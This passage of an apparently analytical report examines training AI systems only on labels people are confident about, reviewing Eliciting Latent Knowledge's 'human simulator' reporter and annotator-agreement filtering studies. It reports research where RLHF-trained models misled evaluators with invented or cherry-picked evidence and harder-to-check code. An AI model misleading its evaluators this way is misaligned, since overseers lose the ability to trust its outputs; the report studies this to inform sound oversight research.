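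The theorem also leaves open whether a student could learn the full task from the easier sub-problem. Computer scientists believe that no fast program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, whatever its training data, so the network's poor scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. Training on confident cases is meant for tasks that people cannot judge but a more capable student can. On those tasks, the theorem gives a reason to expect that the training set will be unrepresentative, but not that the student will fail.

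### When the student learns to predict the supervisor

Even a capable model may learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider training an AI system only on questions that people can answer confidently, and look for situations in which this approach would fail.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the forecast video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. The developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the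 room.

The reporter is trained on simple scenarios, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. Selecting scenarios only by how sure people feel would not be enough, because someone watching a convincing fake may be certain that the diamond is there.

Two reporters fit this training data. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. They agree whenever the person is right. If a thief secretly swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

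A confidence filter can at best make the direct translator fit the training labels as well as the human simulator does. Suppose people judge 100 simple scenarios correctly and are fooled in 200 complicated ones. If the developer trains on all 300 labels, the human simulator fits all of them and the direct translator fits only 100. If the filter removes the complicated scenarios, both reporters fit all 100 remaining labels. If any human mistakes pass the filter, the human simulator fits better again.

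This tie is harder to break than the one in the polish example, where a careful reviewer could correctly label unpolished correct answers and polished wrong ones. The competing rule here is the supervisor's own judgement, so any label people produce using that judgement will agree with it.

Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and can label scenarios that the watchers would get wrong. These labels rule out a reporter that merely simulates a watcher, but not one that simulates a person who carefully checks for every trick a human might think of. The second reporter would fail only on tampering that exploits something no human understands, and the operator's labels don't cover those cases.

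### Replies from simplicity and pretraining

One reply is that training might favour the direct translator because it is simpler. A reporter that simulates a person needs a model of how that person reasons about the world, while the translator only needs to locate a few concepts in calculations the predictor has already done. Developers could strengthen this tendency by penalising complicated reporters.

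Christiano and colleagues answer that the translator may not stay simpler than the human simulator. The simulator's complexity depends on the human, while the translator's depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, finding "diamond" in its calculations could take a long, intricate rule. As predictors become larger and less like people, the simulator could become the simpler of the two.

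Penalising slow reporters is more promising. The simulator must compute what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The translator's speed advantage might grow with the size of the predictor. But if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy, the simulator could still be faster. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training questions might prevent this, but leave the problem open.

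Other penalties have similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator largely ignores that state, so it should earn less reward. However, a reporter could vary its answers without making them more accurate, by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would find consistent with the video.

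Another reply is that the student already has the relevant concepts from pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data before it is trained on the task. The labels then only need to identify the right concept, and a few easy examples may be enough for that. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to develop an understanding of the situation anyway, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Burns and colleagues also give it as a reason to expect weak supervision to work.

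But pretraining could also supply the wrong concept. A model trained to predict human writing has had extensive practice at working out what people would say, so it may find "what a person would conclude" as easily as "what is true". Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may be too optimistic for this reason, since their student models had not learned in pretraining to imitate the small models that supervised them.

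The argument shows that confident labels alone cannot determine which reporter a student becomes, but it doesn't show that the human simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however improbable, because they want methods that will still work for much more capable systems. Their test case assumes a predictor that reasons with a network of variables and probabilities, which they admit is a simplification. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method works even in the worst case. Later sections cover experiments on whether current models carry over what is true or what their supervisor would say.

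### How hard cases can damage performance on easy ones

A student may fail to learn some things from the confident subset, but leaving hard items in the training data could, in theory, make it worse on easy ones. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, call this hard case bias and define it as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

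In one theoretical model of annotation, annotators all agree on easy items and in effect label hard ones at random, though each annotator may favour a different label. These errors are dangerous because hard items may be similar to one another. Random errors spread over the whole dataset tend to cancel out, but errors on a cluster of hard items can pull the trained model's decision boundary in one direction.

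Suppose a model separates "yes" items from "no" items with whichever straight boundary gives the fewest errors on its training labels. In the worst case that Beigman and Beigman Klebanov construct, the hard items lie in a band just inside the "yes" side, with a few easy "yes" items between the band and the true boundary. If the hard items happen to get more "no" labels than "yes" labels, the model can reduce its training errors by moving the boundary to the far side of the band. It then gets those easy items wrong.

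For 10,000 items of which 15% are hard, the paper finds that this damage could reach about 1%. The 1,500 hard items in the band are labelled as if by coin flip, so the difference between the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39. A difference of twice that, about 77, is unusual but possible. Moving the boundary would then improve the model's fit to the labels as long as it got fewer than 77 of the 8,500 easy items wrong, or 0.9%. With a million items the limit falls to about 0.09%, because the damage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training items.

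That result is reassuring for large datasets, but finding the boundary with the fewest errors takes too long on them, so developers use faster methods. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov analyse one that was popular in language processing at the time, the voted perceptron. It adjusts its boundary after every mistake and predicts by a vote among all the boundaries it has used. If the hard items lie far from the true boundary, mistakes on them keep pushing the perceptron's boundary out of place. These mistakes increase in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the method can misclassify a constant share of easy items however large the dataset is.

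The proof for the voted perceptron uses a simplified model in which training shifts the boundary but never tilts it. The paper mistakenly concludes that the boundary is out of place two-thirds of the time. The transition probabilities it lists guarantee only half, which is not enough to decide a vote. Applying the same argument to a narrower band of easy items gives a majority, so the conclusion appears to hold, but with a smaller share of errors.

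Beigman and Beigman Klebanov recommend removing as many hard items as possible from training. They expect a second annotator to expose about half of them through disagreement. That estimate is right if annotators label hard items by flipping a fair coin, but too high if they tend to favor the same label. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate the probability that annotators agree on a hard item by adding the chance that all say "yes" to the chance that all say "no". If two annotators each independently say "yes" to 90% of hard items, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, and a filter that removes items with disagreement catches only 18%.

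These results support filtering only as a way to protect accuracy on easy items, whereas most of the items the student handles in this report's worked example are hard. They also assume that labels on hard items carry no information, so that filtering them out loses nothing. The proofs cover worst-case arrangements and do not show how often hard items reduce accuracy on easy ones in real data. A 2014 experiment, discussed later, set out to test this.

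The 2009 paper also warns that one proposed filter could discard easy items as hard. The filter trains a separate model on each annotator's labels and treats items as hard when the models disagree about them. But hard case bias could cause the models to make different errors on easy items near the true boundary, and so disagree about them. The filter would then remove the most informative examples of where the boundary lies, even though people can label them reliably.

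## What people are sure about, and which items a filter drops

The effect of a confidence filter depends on how often people are confident but wrong, and on how the items they doubt differ from the rest. Both are empirical questions. Psychologists have long studied how confidence relates to accuracy, and more recent work examines people who judge AI output.

### Confidence, difficulty and consensus

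A person's confidence is calibrated if it matches their success rate, so that they are right on 80% of the answers they call 80% certain. Most people's confidence is not calibrated. People are most overconfident on hard questions, and on easy ones they are less overconfident or even underconfident. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, now called the hard–easy effect, in 1977.

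A confidence threshold that works on one set of items may fail on a harder set. Suppose a developer tests reviewers on questions with known answers, and they are right 95% of the time when they claim to be at least 90% sure. Questions with known answers tend to be easier. On the real task, the same reviewers might be right only 75% of the time at the same stated confidence. The share of wrong labels passing the filter would then be 25%, five times what the test suggested, and the developer would have no correct answers to check them against.

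Overconfidence matters more because the surest people are not always the most likely to be right. In work published in 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that people who give the popular answer to a question tend to be surer than people who give another one. The popular answer is usually correct, so confidence is a useful guide on most questions, but when most people are wrong, those who give the wrong answer tend to be surer than those who give the right one.

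Suppose 100 reviewers judge the same argument, and 70 give one answer while 30 give the other. In the majority, 60% feel sure, compared with 30% in the minority. If the majority is right, keeping only the confident labels leaves 42 right and 9 wrong, which raises accuracy from 70% to 82%. If the majority is wrong, it leaves 42 wrong and 9 right, and accuracy falls from 30% to 18%. In both cases the filter increases the majority answer's share of the labels. Measuring agreement instead would not distinguish the two cases, since it is 70% in both.

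### Confidence in AI-written answers

A surface cue can create a false consensus if it sways most people in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone has this effect. They expected annotators to rely more on features such as fluency than on facts that take effort to check. In a first experiment, the researchers showed some annotators replies to a different request. The annotators marked these replies as less factual, even though a statement's truth does not depend on what someone asked. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the details.

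For the main test, the researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and instructed them to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, although they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

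Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more of them in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer in the cautious answers, probably because those were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. That figure alone doesn't show that tone raises scores, because good answers may sound more assertive.

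Hosking and colleagues did not ask annotators how sure they were, so their results show that the labels were biased but not whether confidence was. But if most annotators share the bias, an agreement filter will keep many of the biased labels.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recorded evaluators' confidence and examined what happens when training rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The researchers compared outputs from before and after this training on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students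 had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, with the option of running it on their own tests.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
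|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong on more than half of their two-way choices, which is worse than chance. They also became more likely to be confident that a wrong output was right.

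On the programming task, the payment scheme makes those confidence ratings hard to interpret. Evaluators earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was incorrect, and $2 for being unsure. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming certainty, so evaluators had little reason to admit doubt. Wen and colleagues say they meant to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. On the question-answering task, payment depended only on whether the verdict was correct, so this objection doesn't apply.

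The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose to resemble the evaluators' own checks. Training thus removed the mistakes most likely to raise doubt but left others.

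This matters for any developer who measures a filter's accuracy once and then relies on it, because more wrong outputs will pass the same threshold as training makes outputs more convincing. The experiment used small models and gave evaluators little time, so the effect could be smaller with more careful reviewers. But on tasks where people mostly cannot judge the output, they would have the same difficulty even without a time limit.

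### Whether different signals pick out the same items

In the transcript comparisons by Chang and colleagues, the three annotators agreed more on the 41 pairs they were all certain about than on the other 109. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.545 for the first group and 0.270 for the second. If annotators picked each of the two options about equally often, these values mean any two annotators agreed on roughly 77% of the first group and 64% of the second.

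About a third of the 41 pairs must therefore have split two to one. A filter that kept only the pairs everyone was certain about would reduce coverage to 27% and still include these disagreements.

The two AI judges that filtered the same pairs made a different selection. Mean human confidence barely changed after filtering, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a 0-to-2 scale. People had been just as confident about the 36 pairs the first judge rejected as about the ones it kept. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.2, but there is no sign that the judges removed the pairs people doubted most.

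How much reviewers agree on a label can also differ from how well the evidence supports it. *AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,395 cases in which human reviewers decided which written rule, if any, a social media post broke. Each case had labels from four reviewers, including a quality-control reviewer whose label served as the reference. A language model, Kimi-K3, then assessed whether the rules and the available evidence supported that label and the reviewer's written reasons.

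| Human labels | Supported | Ambiguous | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1,968 | 473 | 245 | 2,686 |
| At least one differs | 303 | 186 | 220 | 709 |

The judge found support for more of the unanimous cases (73%) than the disputed ones (43%). But a filter that required unanimity would still keep 718 cases that the judge called ambiguous or unsupported, and would drop 303 that the judge called supported. Requiring both unanimity and support would leave 58% of the cases.

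The judge may be wrong about many of the 718. When Kimi-K3 moderated test cases from the same period itself, it chose the reference label only 56.2% of the time. Checking someone else's reasons may be easier than choosing a label, but a model with that record is not a reliable standard for human reviewers. Wan and colleagues present the figures as a model's judgements, not as rates of human error. The same table would result if the reviewers shared a mistaken habit or if the judge misread the rules.

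### Which items people dispute

Reviewers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, in which case dropping the item removes a doubtful label. They may also disagree because the item supports more than one answer. In *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied how often each happens in labels of offensive language. They took 2,574 tweets about Covid-19, US presidential elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and had not all agreed. A linguist read the tweets and recorded the most likely reason for each disagreement.

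| Main reason for disagreement | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 703 (67%) | 996 (66%) |
| Ambiguity | 201 (19%) | 302 (20%) |
| Missing information | 142 (13%) | 218 (14%) |
| Sloppy annotation | 10 (1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Subjectivity covers differences in people's beliefs and in how they take swearing or threats. Ambiguity covers sarcasm, metaphor and similar uses of language. Missing information includes tweets that make sense only with the rest of a conversation, and slang and non-standard varieties of English that some annotators may not understand. An agreement filter could therefore drop tweets written the way a particular group writes because the annotators don't know that way of writing, even if members of the group would find the tweets clear.

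Careless errors account for only 12 of the 2,574 tweets. The dataset's creators worked hard to exclude poor annotators, so carelessness is probably more common in other datasets. The other reasons appear in nearly the same proportions in both columns, so a filter that requires all five annotators to agree would drop much the same kinds of tweets as one that requires four, though many more of them.

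These results fit poorly with the previous section's model, in which annotators in effect label hard items by tossing a coin. If people disagree about a swear word in a tweet because they have different standards, their labels are evidence about those standards. Removing such tweets leaves the student with no examples of cases where reasonable people differ. The reasons for disagreement also depend on the task. Sandri and colleagues cite work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement came mostly from vague wording and conclusions that were likely but not certain.

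The linguist inferred the reasons from the text, without asking the annotators. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.591, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and about 40% of all the tweets had more than one plausible reason. Some categories are also partly circular, because the linguist could infer personal bias from the fact that a tweet was about a divisive topic.

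The linguist did not classify the tweets on which everyone agreed, which is a more serious limit for judging a filter. Swearing was common among the disputed tweets, but it may be just as common among the unanimous ones. The counts therefore describe what a filter would drop from this dataset, but not how that differs from what it would keep. The next section covers the balance between offensive and inoffensive tweets, which is easier to compare.

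Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Hosking and colleagues had several people mark the same outputs and measured their agreement on another scale that corrects for chance. Agreement ranged from 0.94 on whether a reply refused the request to 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. An agreement filter applied to these labels would drop more judgements about facts than about refusals. Factual accuracy takes the most effort to check, and an assertive tone also misled people about it.

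Items that people dispute tend to be hard for models as well. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the majority labels from three datasets of toxic or offensive posts, including the one that the disputed tweets came from. For each post, the average probability that the classifier gave to the majority label during training correlated with the share of annotators who chose that label, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45.

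This relationship has many exceptions. It also has more than one possible cause, because a model should give a low probability to a wrong majority label even when the item is easy. Anand and colleagues argue that such items can still be useful. They trained another model to predict each annotator's label separately, and looked at items where the first model had given the majority label a probability below one half. On those items, the new model was more confident about the minority's labels than about the majority's. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with two labels the first model already favoured the minority's answer on every item they selected.

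In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the items that were easy for models from four language test sets. Annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. On one of the sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. If items that are easy for models tend to be those on which people agree, a student will usually score higher on the confident subset than on the full pool, whatever it was trained on.

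### Which comparisons preference datasets leave out

Developers who train on human preferences often discard close comparisons. For its 2024 Llama 3 models, Meta kept pairs in which annotators had marked one reply as better or significantly better than the other and discarded pairs of similar replies. HelpSteer3-Preference drops items on which annotators differ widely and leaves near-ties out of reward-model training.

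A near-tie can mean that two replies are equally good, in which case the student would learn little from the choice, or that one is better in a way annotators missed. Pairs of the second kind are more valuable, but both kinds get ratings near the middle of the scale, so telling them apart requires knowing how the replies really differ.

Chang and colleagues had some of this information, because they had told the agent to behave at a bad, acceptable or good level in each transcript. Their AI judges kept 72% of the pairs that compared bad with good behaviour, but only 57% of those that compared acceptable with good and 53% of those that compared bad with acceptable. The filter favoured large differences, and also favoured friendliness over clarity. Human reviewers might choose differently, because the judges' decisions had little to do with human confidence.

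The preference for friendliness barely shows in the finished dataset, because the researchers generated a replacement, up to twice, whenever the judges rejected a pair. The final 1,000 pairs include 355 on friendliness and 316 on clarity, which is nearly balanced. However, the failed attempts are gone, and every remaining clarity pair is one where both judges could see the intended difference. Counting the pairs on each criterion would not reveal this selection within each one.

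### From a skewed subset to a trained model

A clear difference between the kept and dropped items doesn't show that the kept ones produce a worse student. Testing that requires training with and without the filter and comparing the results. In the moderation study, Wan and colleagues trained the same model on all 3,395 cases, and separately on the 1,968 that were both unanimous and supported. They tested both versions on cases from the same period and on later cases under changed rules.

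| Test cases and measure | Before training | All cases | Confident subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period, exact label | 53.9% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| Same period, allowed or not | 66.1% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Later period, exact label | 53.3% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| Later period, allowed or not | 65.9% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The filter dropped 42% of the cases and changed accuracy by about one point at most, lowering it in one comparison and raising it in three. These are single training runs, so chance could explain every difference. The experiment had no size-matched control, and both test sets use human reference labels that may contain the same kinds of mistake as the training data. It gives no sign that the filter did much harm or good.

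The training scores gave a very different impression. Near the end of training, the model trained on the confident subset earned an average reward of 0.76 for matching the labels, compared with 0.62 for the model trained on everything. Over the same period, both models got worse at choosing the exact label for later cases. The higher reward mostly reflects which cases the filter kept, since the averages were already 0.71 and 0.61 early in training.

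The researchers also tried keeping every case but giving doubtful labels less weight. When a label had strong support, the model's reward depended mostly on matching it. When support was weak, the reward depended mostly on an AI evaluator's rating of how well the model had gathered evidence and applied the rules. Matching a unanimous label counted for 90% of the reward if the label was supported and 18% if it was not. This method reached 55.2% on exact labels in the later period, compared with 52.9% for training on the confident subset.

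Most of that gain probably came from the AI evaluator's ratings, not from the use of confidence. A version that gave a fixed 20% weight to matching the label, however doubtful the label was, reached 54.8%. Adjusting the weight to confidence helped more on the question of whether a later post was allowed, where it scored 67.3% against 66.2% for the best fixed weight.

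## Experiments that drop items on which human annotators disagree

The moderation experiment cannot separate the effects of less data, cleaner labels and a changed mix of cases. Other researchers have at least partly separated these effects in experiments that drop disputed items from human-labelled data. Nearly all of these experiments filter on agreement between annotators, not on stated confidence, so their results apply to a confidence filter only to the extent that it would drop the same items.

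### A gain on clear cases and a loss on disputed ones

In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) tested their 2009 theory's prediction that hard training items cause errors on easy test items, an effect called hard case bias. The task was to decide whether a word appearing for the first time in a text is semantically "old" (related to an earlier word) or new. Twenty annotators judged the words in ten texts. A word counted as easy if at most two annotators or at least 17 called it old, and 54% of words met this standard. Another 38% had a smaller majority of at least 60% and counted as hard. On the remaining 8%, the annotators were so evenly split that the researchers assigned labels by flipping a coin.

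They trained a simple linear classifier on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this 25 times with different random splits.

| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and evenly split | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

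Dropping the hard words raised accuracy on easy words by 1.7 percentage points and lowered it on hard words by 1.1, and both differences were statistically significant. The classifier trained only on easy words had less training data, which cannot explain the gain on easy words but could explain some of the loss on hard words.

With these figures, the filter raises overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of the cases the student is used on are easy. In this report's worked example, where 10% of the answers are clear, a filter with the same effects would lower overall accuracy by about 0.8 points.

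Neither classifier learned much about hard words, though. The one trained only on hard words labeled every word as new in 24 of the 25 rounds, so it scored roughly the same as a model that ignores the input would. On hard words, the other classifiers beat it by less than three points.

The errors on easy words came from words used in rare senses. The classifier had two features, each measuring how strongly a word was related to any earlier word in the text. One was based on word use in *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the other on WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists and defines each word's senses. When a text uses a word in a rare sense, the newspaper score tends to be low, because the articles mostly use the word in its usual sense, but the dictionary score can be high.

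In some of these cases, the dictionary score is right. One text uses both "stall" and "market" for places where things are sold, but the newspaper articles mostly use "stall" as a verb, so only the dictionary score reflects the connection. In other cases, the score reflects a connection no reader would make. It linked "deck", from "observation deck", to "buy", because "deck" can also mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Annotators mostly called "deck" new, but enough of them disagreed to make it a hard word.

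A classifier trained on words like "deck" relied less on the dictionary score. When it labeled an easy word old, it was right 92.1% of the time, up from 84%. But it found only 42.2% of the easy words that were old, down from 53.3%, because it now missed connections like the one between "stall" and "market".

In this example, the label on the hard item was reasonable. The classifier made mistakes because its two features could not distinguish a rare sense that fits the text from one that does not. As in the situation described earlier, the model could not represent the true rule, so the mix of training items determined which errors it made. A model that uses the surrounding text might learn from "deck" and still classify "stall" correctly. The coin-flip labels, which were the concern of the 2009 theory, made no significant difference.

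### The opposite pattern in other language tasks

Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, filtered the training data for five language tasks by annotator agreement and found gains mainly on disputed test items. They measured agreement on each item with Krippendorff's alpha and tried a mild cutoff and a strict one. They left the test data unfiltered, so it included disputed items, which they also scored separately. Higher scores are better, but the political bias and sadness scores are correlations, so they are not comparable with those for the other three tasks.

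| Task | No filter, all items and hard items | Mild filter, all and hard | Strict filter, all and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias in blog sentences | 0.236, 0.144 | 0.231, 0.210 | 0.140, 0.010 |
| Checking whether software removed word endings correctly | 0.797, 0.568 | 0.796, 0.569 | not tested |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513, 0.330 | 0.543, 0.361 | 0.499, 0.304 |
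| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790, 0.370 | 0.810, 0.382 | 0.771, 0.310 |
| Sadness in headlines | 0.446, 0.115 | 0.453, 0.265 | 0.326, 0.059 |

The mild filter produced a statistically significant gain on four of the tasks, either overall or on hard items. In the political bias task, it removed about 15% of the sentences, roughly the ones that counted as hard in testing. The model then did better on hard sentences without having trained on any. The most likely explanation is that the labels on those sentences had hurt training more than they helped.

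These gains are less certain than they look. Where a task offered more than two possible cutoffs, Jamison and Gurevych chose the mild cutoff that gave the best results on hard items in a separate development set. This choice makes gains on hard items more likely than gains elsewhere. The sadness task, which shows the largest improvement, had only 100 headlines, of which 20 were hard.

The strict filter lowered the overall score on all four tasks where Jamison and Gurevych tried it. On the sentence-pair task, it kept only about a quarter of the 800 pairs. They attribute the lower scores to a lack of training data, which is plausible, but they had no size-matched control. The mild filter's gains are easier to interpret because they came despite the reduction in training data.

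### Whether disputed labels carry information

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, controlled both the size and the class balance of their training sets. They collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about three topics. Sandri and colleagues later used this data to study why annotators disagree.

A filter that required unanimity would have changed the balance of this dataset considerably.

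| Agreement | Inoffensive, share of all tweets | Offensive, share of all tweets | Offensive share at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 34.12% | 8.05% | 19% |
| Four against one | 19% | 10.35% | 35% |
| Three against two | 15.56% | 12.92% | 45% |

About 31% of all tweets were offensive by majority vote, compared with 19% of those on which annotators were unanimous. Filtering out the tweets on which annotators disagreed would keep half of the inoffensive tweets but only a quarter of the offensive ones.

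The relative change could be larger in ordinary data. The researchers had deliberately chosen many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed. They then estimated how annotators would have labeled all 400,000 tweets from which they drew the sample. By that estimate, 11.4% of all the tweets were offensive, but only about 5% of the tweets on which annotators would be unanimous were offensive.

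The training experiments did not test this shift. Leonardelli and colleagues built a set of 900 tweets at each agreement level, half offensive and half inoffensive, with equal numbers from the three topics. They used these sets to train BERT, a pretrained language model. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that belong to a class with the share of the class that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

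| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four against one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three against two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and four against one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and three against two | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700. Adding 900 of the most disputed tweets to the unanimous ones doubled the training set but lowered the score by 2.3 points. Adding tweets on which annotators split four to one instead raised the score slightly. The experiment shows which agreement levels are most useful, but it did not directly compare filtered tweets with a random sample of the same size.

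The disputed labels were not random. When the researchers replaced the labels on the three-against-two tweets with coin flips, the model trained on those tweets alone fell from 0.639 to 0.505, and the model trained on all 2,700 fell from 0.745 to 0.719. This contradicts the assumption, used in the theory of hard case bias, that labels on hard items are uninformative. Still, adding the disputed tweets to the other 1,800 did not improve the model, and labels that are better than guesses can even hurt a model that already has more reliable examples.

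Scores also depended heavily on how much annotators had agreed about the test tweets.

| Training tweets | Unanimous test tweets | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unanimous | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 900 three against two | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 1,800 unanimous and four against one | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that training sets with high or mild agreement work better on every kind of test tweet. That is true of the 1,800-tweet set, but it had twice as much data. At equal size, training on disputed tweets gave a slightly better score on disputed test tweets than training on unanimous ones (0.567 compared with 0.552), though the difference is small enough to be chance. Any benefit was limited to disputed test tweets, since training on disputed tweets lowered the model's score on unanimous test tweets by 18.5 points.

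### What happens as the filter tightens

In larger or harder tasks, a strict filter can do more harm by discarding data than good by improving label accuracy. Tarride, Faine and colleagues (2023), in *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations*, trained a model to read council records written in Belfort, France, between 1790 and 1946. Volunteers transcribed 24,105 lines, but only 37% of lines had two human transcriptions, so they added two automatic transcriptions of each line. They combined the versions by a vote on each character and measured how closely the versions matched the combined text.

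| Agreement required | Share of training lines kept | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.95% | 17.08% |
| 90% | 75.7% | 5.53% | 17.38% |
| 97% | 50.3% | 7.13% | 21.13% |
| 99% | 29.3% | 8.51% | 23.48% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's discussion gives a character error of 7% for the strictest filter, close to the table's figure for the 97% threshold. In both, errors rose with each step.

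Tarride and colleagues suggest two causes, the smaller training set and the loss of the most challenging lines. They did not compare training sets of equal size, but their choice of test lines favours the smaller training set as the explanation. The test set contained only lines that two people had transcribed identically, which tend to be short and legible. A strict filter makes the training lines more like these test lines, so the change in the mix of lines should have helped, if it had any effect. The results cannot show how the filter affected performance on illegible lines, because the test set left them out.

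Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021), in *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, scored their models on disputed items as well. Seven pathologists classified each of 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous, and the majority decided the label. The researchers trained an image classifier on images with different levels of agreement and tested it on 977 others, regardless of agreement. The scores below, each averaged over ten training runs, give the probability that the model ranks a random precancerous image above a random benign one, so 50% is chance.

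| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| All seven agree | 79.9% |
| Six agree | 83.1% |
| Six or seven agree | 84.6% |
| Five or more agree | 85.1% |
| All images | 84.5% |

Requiring unanimity lowered the score by 4.6 points, while removing only the four-to-three splits may have raised it slightly. The scores in the last three rows are within about one standard deviation of each other. Wei and colleagues deliberately did not match the sizes of the training sets. In a separate experiment, training on 800 images drawn at random, half from each class, gave 79.3%, so using fewer images can by itself lower the score as much as requiring unanimity did.

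Training set size mattered much less when the classifier was pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. It then scored 92.4% with 800 images and 92.7% with the full training set. The researchers did not repeat the agreement experiment with this pretrained classifier. A strict filter might have hurt its performance much less, which matters because most student models today start from extensive pretraining.

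### Dropping labels that a radiologist hedged

One medical study comes closer to filtering on stated confidence. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. A program read each report and marked every finding as present, absent or uncertain. It used "uncertain" for hedged wording such as "may represent", but also for ambiguous phrases such as "heart size is stable", which do not indicate doubt.

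The researchers compared five ways of treating the uncertain labels. One was to ignore them in training, as a confidence filter would. The model could still learn about other findings from an X-ray with an uncertain label for one, so this method discarded less data than removing the whole image would. The test labels came from three other radiologists, who examined 200 sets of X-rays. They could not abstain, because the researchers counted "uncertain likely" as present and "uncertain unlikely" as absent. The scores use the same measure as those for the colon images, expressed as a fraction of 1.

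| Finding | Share of training labels uncertain | Ignored | Counted as absent | Counted as present | Replaced by a model's estimate | Treated as a third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
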